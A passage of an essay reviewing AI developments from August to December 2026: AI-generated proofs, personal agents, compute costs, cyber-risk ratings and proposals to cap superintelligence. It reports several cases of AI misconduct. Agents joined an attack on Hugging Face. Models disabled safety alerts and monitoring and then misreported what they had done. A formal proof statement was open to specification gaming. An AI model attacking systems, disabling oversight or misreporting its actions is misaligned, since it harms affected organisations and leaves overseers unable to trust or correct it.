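One of the ten concerns a quantum game that its two players can't be sure of winning, and how fast their chance of winning every copy falls as they play more copies at once. Henry Yuen, who works on quantum information, proved in 2016 that it falls at a polynomial rate and left open whether it falls exponentially, which is much faster. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls giving the problem to GPT-5.5, an older public model, a month before the announcement, without much progress. OpenAI's system then proved the exponential version. Yuen also wrote that he fell in love with the problem as a graduate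 student and wouldn't want to trade that experience for anything.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a bigger result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or break down in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents found a blow-up under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, running on a model that the public could not use. The agents took 88 hours, according to Torres's *Navier-Stokes provenance dispute, Fields Medalists declaration, AI peer review* (2026). If every agent ran throughout, that is about a century of continuous work by one agent. AI could therefore grant this wish, but hardly anyone could have afforded it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution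 overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) put the cost in the millions of dollars.

### Yang–Mills: was it the right theorem?

Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954, describes among other things the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), four Nobel Prizes in physics depend on it. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Solving another Millennium Prize Problem requires that proof and a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

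On 26 October OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the existence of the pure theory, the version without quarks. The mass gap was still open in late November, so half of the wish had been granted. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain puzzles are for computers. According to DoNews, OpenAI assigned a team of outside experts to each finding to check the proof, explain it, trace the earlier work it used and decide how to publish it.

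David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chairs the team of five for Yang–Mills. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the Lean proof used the definitions physicists and mathematicians normally use. Lean can't check this. It can confirm that an object meets a list of conditions, but if the list omits a condition that makes a theory Yang–Mills, a different, simpler theory might also pass.

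The team found a gap of this kind. By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had concluded that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The model had therefore built the right thing, although a weaker result would also have satisfied OpenAI's formal statement. Specification gaming exploits such gaps. Closing this one took five physicists about a month, even though the problem was stated unusually precisely.

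The team also found that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier work it relies on. The team had meanwhile come under pressure for keeping the material private while checking it. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that they planned to release the Lean version first and the 1,147 written pages later. On 25 November they published everything else they had, marked as unassessed, and said that physicists as a whole should decide how long such a group may hold back results.

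### Matrix multiplication: nine quarters

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024 they had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371.

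AI found the value of ω in two stages. On 2 October OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an independent proof by Rafael Pass. It also describes work by Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam, who extended the bound to every number system of the relevant kind and showed that this sort of argument cannot give a bound below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the result for other researchers and gives an explicit algorithm.

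On 24 November OpenAI released the other half, a proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. If a faster method existed, it could be used to shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. For n of 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. The paper also proves that any method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for that n.

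Those figures ignore the constant factors in front of the powers, and Maier explains that the discovery won't make practical computing faster. It is still a remarkable answer, partly because most experts had hoped for a different one. The proof rules out any method with an exponent of 2, so no AI can grant a wish for one.

### The Riemann hypothesis: a proof nobody can explain

Anthropic, not OpenAI, produced the most famous result of the year, so it counts towards Altman's forecast only if his "we" meant humanity.

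The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the interesting zeros of a particular function lie on one line. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays very near its expected value. In August Anthropic asked a research version of its model Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but found something else about the distribution of primes, wrote that up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Claude's response is a good example of how a machine should handle a wish it can't grant, unlike the behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

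Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked on with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) follows the timeline in Alpöge's note, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which settles a similar question about curves over finite number systems. The method constructs a polynomial with a zero of high multiplicity at every point to be counted. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if the zero at each point has multiplicity m, there are at most d/m points.

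Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for getting round this, a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude's suggestion came late in the argument.

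The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers compiled it, ran it through several independently written kernels and confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it. But Alpöge admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose that ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to publish.

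Mathematicians wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and why. Claude and Alpöge fully granted the first wish but have so far hardly granted the second, though Alpöge expects people to simplify the proof massively. The demand for an explanation was clear on 1 December, when hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes.

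Written explanations can also be misleading. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof published with it. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but anyone who studies the written proof is learning a different argument from the one Lean checked.

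### Who asked for the theorems?

By the end of 2026, AI could solve many hard mathematical problems on request, but at least some of the most famous ones still required expert guidance. Torres cites Quanta's report that most of the 377 results in OpenAI's October collection came from a single prompt, which is close to how a genie grants a wish. The Riemann proof, however, needed weeks of guidance from a specialist, and mathematicians directed the Navier–Stokes agents.

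As Altman had imagined, people chose these problems, but most of them worked at AI companies. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It added that OpenAI had cited an advisory group on mathematics and AI in its own support, although the group's first piece of advice to companies was not to test advanced problems on internal models. Gross's team also wrote that it had neither expected nor asked for the Yang–Mills claim. According to Torres, 25 Fields Medal winners had signed a declaration in September calling the companies' focus on benchmarks "severely misaligned" with the goals of mathematics.

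Requiring mathematicians' permission to prove a theorem would be odd, and the public may reasonably care more about the answers than about who finds them. The complaint is stronger when it concerns other people's unfinished work. Axios explained that the Navier–Stokes announcement left researchers unsure whether they could safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. A mathematician who fears that an AI company will use 10,000 agents to solve the same problem first may decide not to share any work with its tools.

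*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the Outcome Pump, arguing that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes making better AI. Some AI research can be tested, since a researcher can measure whether a change makes a model train faster. But it is much harder to test whether a researcher has chosen the right properties for a model to have.

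### Errands in a user's accounts

Most people want help with everyday tasks, such as dealing with an insurance company, more than they want a theorem proved. For these tasks, OpenAI offers a personal agent called a Dot. It launched Dots in September for customers on its more expensive plans and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts its user connects, and can do so without being prompted. In March, OpenAI had given up on handling purchases for shoppers, a business it re-entered with Dots.

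Dots are the closest thing yet to the persistent agents that Altman described in July. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's core product, had told the Financial Times that the company wanted to build an agent to help "across everything in your life", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. Many people in rich countries can afford the $20 price, though the plan limits how much work the agent can do.

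A Dot can't send email from an account that its user hasn't connected, but one connection covers many actions, from confirming a dentist's appointment to resigning from a job. ChatGPT Work gave users finer controls, including some control over when the agent checks in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. The agent could also start work in response to an event, such as the arrival of an email.

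An errand is harder to check than a proof. To find out whether an agent booked the best hotel, you would have to repeat the search yourself. You may also never learn that the agent missed an email it should have answered.

### When should an agent ask first?

Suppose an agent is right about what its user wants with probability p. Asking costs the user c in time and attention, and a mistake costs L. If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. It should therefore act unasked only if (1 − p)L is less than c, which means that p must be above 1 − c/L. With an interruption worth 50 cents and some invented costs for mistakes, the thresholds look like this:

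| Action | Cost of a mistake | How sure the agent should be |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder printer paper | $5 | 90% |
| Book a restaurant | $20 | 97.5% |
| Email the user's employer | $5,000 | 99.99% |

A single setting for all of an agent's actions would therefore work badly, because the agent would either pester people about printer paper or take big risks with their jobs. The agent also has to estimate its own reliability and how bad a mistake would be, and people differ a lot in how much they mind a wrong email. Even an agent that meets the threshold will annoy its owner. If it makes 20 decisions a day like the restaurant booking and is right 97.5% of the time, it gets one wrong every two days on average.

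The calculation assumes the agent is trying to do what its user wants. The Hugging Face agents seem to have understood that they shouldn't attack, but most attacked anyway. An agent like that could be 99.99% sure of its user's wishes and still act against them.

### Wishes that nobody made

OpenAI had been moving towards unprompted agents for some time. Its earlier product ChatGPT Pulse prepared daily research for each user without a specific request. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, explained this approach in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* by observing that a chatbot needs specific instructions and a user who knows what AI can do. VentureBeat found people unsure what Pulse was for. Some asked whether it would distract users, though an agent is meant to save them work.

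In his August interview with Heath for TIME, Altman also described products that act before anyone asks them to. This fits his July complaint that people's ambitions are too low, because a genie that makes suggestions could help unambitious people a lot. It might notice that someone is paying too much for electricity, or that they have mentioned a symptom three times in a month and should see a doctor. People with little time or technical knowledge may benefit the most.

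The claim that people choose the wishes is weaker when an AI agent proposes them or acts without being asked. Someone who asks for a cheaper electricity contract has chosen the goal, but if the agent suggests the switch, the user only decides whether to accept it. If the agent switches the contract and reports it afterwards, the user can only decide whether to reverse it. Most people rarely change default settings, so many would keep the new contract even if they would not have asked for it.

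The company that builds the agent then has a lot of influence over what people come to want, because it decides how readily the agent acts and which opportunities the agent looks for. An agent that makes purchases might also favour sellers who pay its maker, and users would have trouble detecting this if each purchase looked reasonable. Altman could keep most of his promise by having agents suggest actions freely but act unasked only on goals the user has set, and by making every action easy to see and undo.

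### Proteins and dinner

In the physical world, a model can often produce a plan but needs something else to carry it out. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 24 November 2026, describes an attempt to design new proteins that bind, or stick, to five chosen targets. Biologists normally use specialised models for this, while GPT-6 is a general-purpose family that worked by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a later version, showed evidence of binding across all five targets. Specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

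About 11% of the protein designs bound their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report in Nature. That rate may be quite good, because a laboratory can test many designs and discard the failures. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, the probability that at least one of n designs works would be 1 − 0.89ⁿ, which is about 90% for 20 designs and 99% for 40. The real chances would differ between targets, and similar designs would tend to fail together, so a difficult target might need many more.

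Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine. A drug has to reach the right part of the body, have a useful effect there and not poison the patient, and researchers need years of trials to find out whether it does. AI can now help to grant a wish for a protein that sticks to a chosen target, but the wish people actually have is for a cure, which takes much longer to test. This is one reason medical breakthroughs may come later than the theorems.

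Household wishes depend on robots or people. Altman has forecast useful robots for 2027 or later, and OpenAI's former Sora team turned to robotics only in the spring of 2026. In the meantime, an agent with a payment card can grant a wish for dinner by ordering it, as long as a cook and a courier are available. The AI-managed café that Wiblin discussed also had human staff. Software can do much more when it can hire people, but someone has to pay for their labour.

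### More code, but not many more programs

Many things people want from work have no agreed test. On 10 November the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

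Programming is a useful test because it contains both kinds of task. A computer can check whether code runs and passes its tests, but whether anyone needs the program is an open-ended question. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that AI can increase the amount of acceptable code, although the order also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes.

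Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could explain most of the difference. Suppose coding takes up a fraction f of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else stays the same. Releases then grow by a factor of 1/(1 − f + f/2.8), which equals 1.3 when f is about 0.36. Under the same assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. That work includes deciding what to build, reviewing code and talking to customers.

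This is only an illustration, because the 180% figure is the top of a range and measures activity rather than speed. Another possible explanation is that developers are writing more code that nobody runs, or better programs that each count as only one release in the data. Firms may also need a few years to reorganise around faster coding, as factories did with electric motors, in which case releases will catch up. Agents that can review code and run customer interviews would also reduce the rest of the work.

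The downloads are harder to dismiss. People have limited time to use software, and a slightly better note-taking app doesn't give them more. If AI grants a developer's wish for a finished app but nobody wants the app, it hasn't granted the developer's real wish, which was probably for users or income.

### Forecasts that were too low

The gap between code and useful software is not a good reason to expect AI to stall. On 24 October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

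Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Yudkowsky noted that a week before Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

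FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis are both from mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, so we can learn little from them about open-ended wishes. Revenue is broader evidence, because businesses pay for results they find useful even when nobody can score them precisely. But a firm can spend a great deal on AI coding before it knows whether anyone will download the software. Todd's results are therefore a strong reason to take "close" seriously for checkable wishes and a weaker one for "any wish". They also suggest that chief executives' predictions are slightly too optimistic, and that almost everyone else's are too pessimistic by a larger margin.

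### AGI by the end of 2026?

A month after the genie remark, Altman told Heath that he expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of 2026. As of 5 December, that deadline was less than four weeks away.

The word "internally" makes the claim harder to judge because OpenAI's most capable models were not public, so the company might have something outsiders can't examine. Altman had also argued in July that AGI is a process and not a particular model. The charter's test, whether AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, is still the fairest one, since OpenAI wrote it before it knew what its models would be good at.

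OpenAI's published results from August to early December don't show that its models pass this test. They show a system that outperforms nearly all humans at proving theorems and is very good at writing code, which covers some of the most highly paid work, but not one that outperforms people at running a café, managing a team or deciding which software is worth building. OpenAI could make a convincing case by giving the system a broad sample of real jobs for several months and having employers compare its work with that of experienced people, but it would need to have started already to have the results by 31 December.

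## Who would get the wishes, and within what limits: August to December 2026

In July Altman hoped that the first wishes would lead to a world where many more people could have many more wishes. How soon that can happen depends largely on compute, because someone has to pay for the chips and electricity an agent uses every hour it works. By the autumn OpenAI had learned how to spend more on a single problem than most people earn in a lifetime.

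### What one wish costs

The clearest price is for the Navier–Stokes proof. Altman discussed it in October on Cheeky Pint, the podcast hosted by Stripe's John Collison. In a Chinese translation of the interview, Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), he puts the compute for that one proof at about $10 million. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, that is roughly $11 for each hour of an agent's work. At that rate, other budgets would buy this much:

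| Budget | Work by one agent |
|---|---|
| $20, a month's subscription | under two hours |
| $10,000 | five weeks |
| $100,000 | a year |
| $10 million | a century |

The first row understates what people could get done in everyday use, because an errand doesn't need OpenAI's best unreleased model and cheaper models can run for much longer on the same money. But someone with only $20 a month to spend would need to save for almost 42,000 years to pay for the proof.

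Altman told Collison he would bet that, a year after the proof, OpenAI could produce it again for a hundredth of the cost, using smarter models and better ways of organising agents. That would be $100,000, which a mathematics department could afford. Two more years at the same rate would bring the price down to $10. He also mentioned a slower rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, at which the fall from the original $10 million to $10 would take six years.

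In the meantime, people with more compute will move on to harder wishes. Altman said that a few years ago, spending more than a dollar on one question hardly helped, because nobody knew how to turn extra compute into a better answer. Now a customer can use a team of agents, or 10,000 teams at once. He conceded that the gap between how most people use AI and how the most advanced users do is widening.

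How much this gap matters depends on the wish. Nobody needs to prove the Navier–Stokes result twice, so one rich customer's wish can benefit everyone if the customer publishes the answer. Altman told Collison that humanity should share basic science and that OpenAI shouldn't withhold major discoveries. He also said OpenAI had more results than the 700 or so proofs it had published, and was still working out how to handle the rest.

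Other wishes involve competing with someone else. Altman thinks the outcome is obvious when two companies want the same thing and one can spend $10,000 on compute while the other can spend $100,000. He called the allocation of compute a big question for society. Cheaper compute doesn't solve this, because the richer company also gets more for its money. Both sides in a lawsuit could get much better legal advice than they have today, and the poorer side could still be just as likely to lose.

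Altman said OpenAI staff have a lot of discretion over the compute they use, that heavy use counts against them when they seek promotion, and that anyone who can show that a project is very important will get support. OpenAI let its mathematics researchers use compute without a limit for a week, and has spent several hundred million dollars of compute on mathematics in total. A mathematician outside OpenAI with an equally good idea has to find the money for compute.

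### A price for the wish or for the work

OpenAI charges software developers by the token, which Altman dislikes. Cheeky Pint lists the last part of the episode as "Token pricing is fake." According to Huxiu's summary, OpenAI had planned to drop token pricing with its next generation of models and quote one price per task. Customers objected strongly and preferred to pay by the token, even if it cost more, because they didn't want a price they couldn't inspect.

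Suppose an agent might need between one and ten million tokens to repair a program. At the $30 per million that OpenAI charged for Sol's output in July, the customer would owe between $30 and $300 and would learn the amount only afterwards. A fixed price of $100 moves that risk to OpenAI, which can spread it over thousands of jobs. It also makes it easier for OpenAI to charge according to what the job is worth to the buyer, so a law firm might pay more than a student for the same work. That could help the student, but customers would have to trust OpenAI to set prices fairly.

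Customers can already limit what they spend. Altman said that if you tell an agent to do its best within a $10,000 budget, it will understand and keep to the limit. This makes the bill predictable, but the customer may not know in advance whether $10,000 is enough.

### Ten trillionaires

Unequal access to compute could lead to a future that Altman described on Core Memory in April, in which everybody feels about ten times richer but perhaps ten people become trillionaires. The alternatives he described were a more equal but less prosperous future and Brockman's version, in which everyone has compute.

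The power a trillion dollars would give one person is a bigger problem than the money everyone else would go without. If ten people had a trillion dollars each and governments divided it all among eight billion people, everyone would get a one-time payment of $1,250. That would hardly matter to people who had just become ten times richer. But a trillion dollars would pay for about ten million agents, at $11 an hour each, to work around the clock for a year. One person could have a workforce larger than any company's, without employees who might resign or talk to a journalist.

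Brockman's future would reduce that danger, but equal access to compute doesn't produce equal results. The AI Corner describes his vision as an extreme meritocracy that works through access instead of redistribution. If people could sell their share of compute, much of it would end up with those who use agents best, though the sellers would at least have the money. If they couldn't, Altman's complaint to Morse about low ambitions suggests that many people would leave theirs idle.

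OpenAI's business model makes the first future more likely. "We rent or buy compute, and then we resell it at a margin," Altman said on Core Memory, adding that demand is unlimited. A reseller with too little compute to meet demand will tend to sell to whoever pays the most. OpenAI can reserve some for cheap plans, and the $20 price for Dots shows that it wants a mass market. By October, though, the widening gap that Altman described to Collison looked a lot like the first future, with better AI for nearly everyone and vastly more of it for a few.

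### One superintelligence or a trillion

On Cheeky Pint, Altman also described the sort of AI he wants those people to have. He said he would much rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion, according to *OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future, as Anthropic Goes Public*, from the newsletter of commentator Michael Parekh (2026). Altman argued that society, for all its flaws, is remarkably robust because many people cooperate and keep each other in check. He used to worry that AI was heading towards one centralised mind, but the success of teams of agents made him more hopeful.

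The argument works only if the AIs differ from one another. If each AI has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous plan, three that make independent mistakes will all miss it only 0.1% of the time. Three copies of the same model may all miss it for the same reason, which would keep the chance close to 10%. During the Hugging Face breach, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack, and only a few tried to restrain the others. Collison suggested giving models competing incentives so that they would watch each other, and Altman thought the idea was promising. It would probably work better with models from several companies.

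A trillion AIs could also give one company a lot of power. In October OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave. Parekh explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what developers allow. Parekh argued in 2024 that, among billions of AIs, any one AI is as unlikely to take over the world as any one human. That comparison is weaker if one company trains most of the AIs and can quickly change their rules.

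In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile P. Torres (2026) objects that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent. Altman replied on Cheeky Pint that OpenAI releases its tools gradually and puts them in ordinary people's hands. He contrasted this with a future in which a few people in a few square miles of San Francisco decide where humanity is going while everyone else sits at home on a basic income.

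Gradual release lets the public see what is coming and complain about it. But buying a product is different from agreeing to its effects on other people. Someone who never subscribes to ChatGPT will still live with whatever it does to jobs and computer security, and can try to influence the Model Spec only by sending OpenAI a comment.

### Selling a model with dangerous skills

OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, which makes wide access to them much harder to defend than wide access to a machine that books restaurants. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that each had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The institute said this supported OpenAI's rating.

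OpenAI still sells these models. In mid-September, Fortune called Astra the company's latest public model, a few weeks after OpenAI had paused training partly because of Astra's hacking ability. The public version has safeguards, and OpenAI keeps its most capable systems, such as the one that solved Navier–Stokes, for internal use.

The safeguards include refusals. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI keeps firm limits where it thinks safety requires them, and treats everything else as a default that developers and users can change. The first of the spec's five values is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people want instead of just following their words, and another is minimising harm. A genie that followed the spec would therefore understand a request to break into a hospital's computers and still refuse it. According to Parekh, OpenAI admits that its models don't yet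 fully follow the spec.

Refusals also block legitimate requests, as Hugging Face's staff found when they tried to analyse the July attack. If OpenAI loosened the rules for people who say they are defenders, attackers would claim to be defenders too. OpenAI could check customers' identities and give more freedom to established security teams, but a volunteer who maintains important free software might then have trouble qualifying.

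Altman's best argument for wide release is that defenders need these models too. In October, people using AI found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. Altman told Collison that the first day had gone much better than he had feared, though he was careful not to declare victory. Some companies took their services offline for an hour, used OpenAI's models to find and fix the problem, and came back online. He also warned that a company that keeps its technology to itself creates a large gap between what AI can do and what the public is ready for.

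This argument is strongest when someone can repair the flaw quickly. An attacker needs only one computer that nobody has updated, and some machines run for years without maintenance. The balance could shift toward defenders if AI makes it cheap to rewrite old software completely, as Altman expects. Until then, each more capable release gives both sides better tools, but defenders have more work to do.

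The models have also been unreliable for well-meaning users. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) describes two incidents, disclosed by OpenAI in October, involving GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. While helping to repair systems, the models wrongly switched off safety alerts and connections to monitoring tools, then gave accounts that didn't match what they had done. OpenAI had no good explanation yet, and the models may simply have made mistakes.

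### The discovery that OpenAI kept back

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the US government about the flaws and withheld their methods. American security agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat to the public.

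Withholding the methods was sensible because replacing a kind of cryptography means changing an enormous number of devices and programs, while a software company can repair a bug in a day. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, moved up their own switch to newer cryptography to the first half of 2027, according to the Chinese portal ifeng's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026). Someone who learned the methods today would have many months to use them.

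However, the decision is awkward for Altman's view that access should be wide. On Core Memory he had mocked AI companies that say, in effect, "We have built a bomb," and then offer protection only to the customers they choose. Eight months later, OpenAI announced a dangerous discovery and shared the details only with a government. Unlike those companies, OpenAI wasn't selling the secret, and everyone can protect themselves by adopting the newer standards without knowing how the attack works. But two companies and one government now know how to weaken systems that everyone else depends on, which is the kind of concentrated power Altman warned about in July.

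He accepted a large role for the state in this case. In ifeng's translation of his interview the next day, he said governments had reasonably decided that they should settle who sees what, when, and in what order the work happens. He also said the labs can't work only on defence, because testing a new code's strength means looking for ways to attack it, and those attacks may also work on the old codes.

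### From a safety case to a ceiling

Altman grew more willing to limit AI itself during the autumn that ended with OpenAI's restraint over cryptography. In a September interview with Fortune, he said OpenAI shouldn't train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it is aligned with what they intend. He called the Hugging Face breach OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. He wanted AI companies to report serious accidents more openly, and the US and China to cooperate on safety rules while they compete.

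In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026), Altman said he would have no problem standing up to investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop. He called a stock market listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it wouldn't happen before 2027. He hinted at a pact with other companies to slow down while safety work caught up. The same weekend, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to his company.

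A month later Altman sounded less ready to go first. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had told staff about three proposals for developing AI safely. According to Huxiu's account of that report, countries could create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the leading labs could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop everyone else. Altman preferred the inspectorate and clearly opposed the single dominant company. But he also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors while it waited for an agreement.

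This is a familiar problem in arms control. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each does better by racing if it expects the others to race. Altman's September promise to stop and his October refusal to fall behind are consistent if he meant that OpenAI would stop for a clear danger but not for a vague one. However, the July breach showed that a danger can stay vague to the people in charge until after it has happened.

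Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should empower people as much as possible, and that this was a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that labs would have to show that their safeguards work before each step up in capability.

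The proposal also covers AI that does what people want. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Such a system might faithfully grant every wish while its owners gradually lost the ability to tell what they were agreeing to.

### How would anyone measure the ceiling?

OpenAI suggested that inspectors measure perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually comes next, its perplexity over N tokens is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one in three has a perplexity of 3. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on intelligence would be set as a minimum perplexity.

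The score takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the text and how to divide it into tokens. It also falls fairly smoothly as models improve, which makes it useful for spotting trends. OpenAI had begun publishing scores for its internal models so that people could see how fast those models were getting smarter.

But perplexity describes a single model, and much of the progress in 2026 came from running many copies together. In *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a second translation of the December interview on ifeng, Altman calls teams of agents a new, additional dimension of scaling. Ten thousand agents can prove a theorem that one can't, even though the model's perplexity is the same. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and keep gaining power by buying chips to run more agents. Altman said OpenAI would link the limit to safety evaluations and to the gap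 between models and people, which would help if the evaluators tested whole teams.

The gap between models and people is also hard to define. By one reading, models have already crossed any sensible limit in mathematics, since nobody fully understands Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof is harmless because a simple program can check it and it has no direct effect on the world. A plan for a company's finances that nobody understood would be much more worrying, even from a weaker model.

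### "On the eve of the singularity"

Altman returned to the subject on The a16z Show on 6 December, with Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and Erik Torenberg. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the SF crowd is right" and that we are "on the eve of the singularity". In July, less than five months earlier, he had told Morse we were in it. Taken literally, his December remark put the singularity further away, despite the astonishing results in between.

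Altman probably didn't mean to take anything back. In the same conversation, he said the strangest part of living through the singularity so far had been a distorted sense of time. In the second ifeng translation, he says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly well, but he can't confidently predict 2029. That is closer to Vinge's singularity, in which people can no longer foresee what comes next, than to the gentle process in Altman's 2025 essay.

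Altman's examples of wishes had become more ambitious. He said the next generation of models, given "a ton of compute and a data loop of some sort", would invent things that people couldn't have invented before. His small example was a new video game, his medium one was a new chip, and his very big ones were "maybe space elevators or nanobots". He was certain of the trend but thought the order of the inventions was unpredictable. He also expected the common cold to disappear, but said he didn't know how much physical experiments would slow progress.

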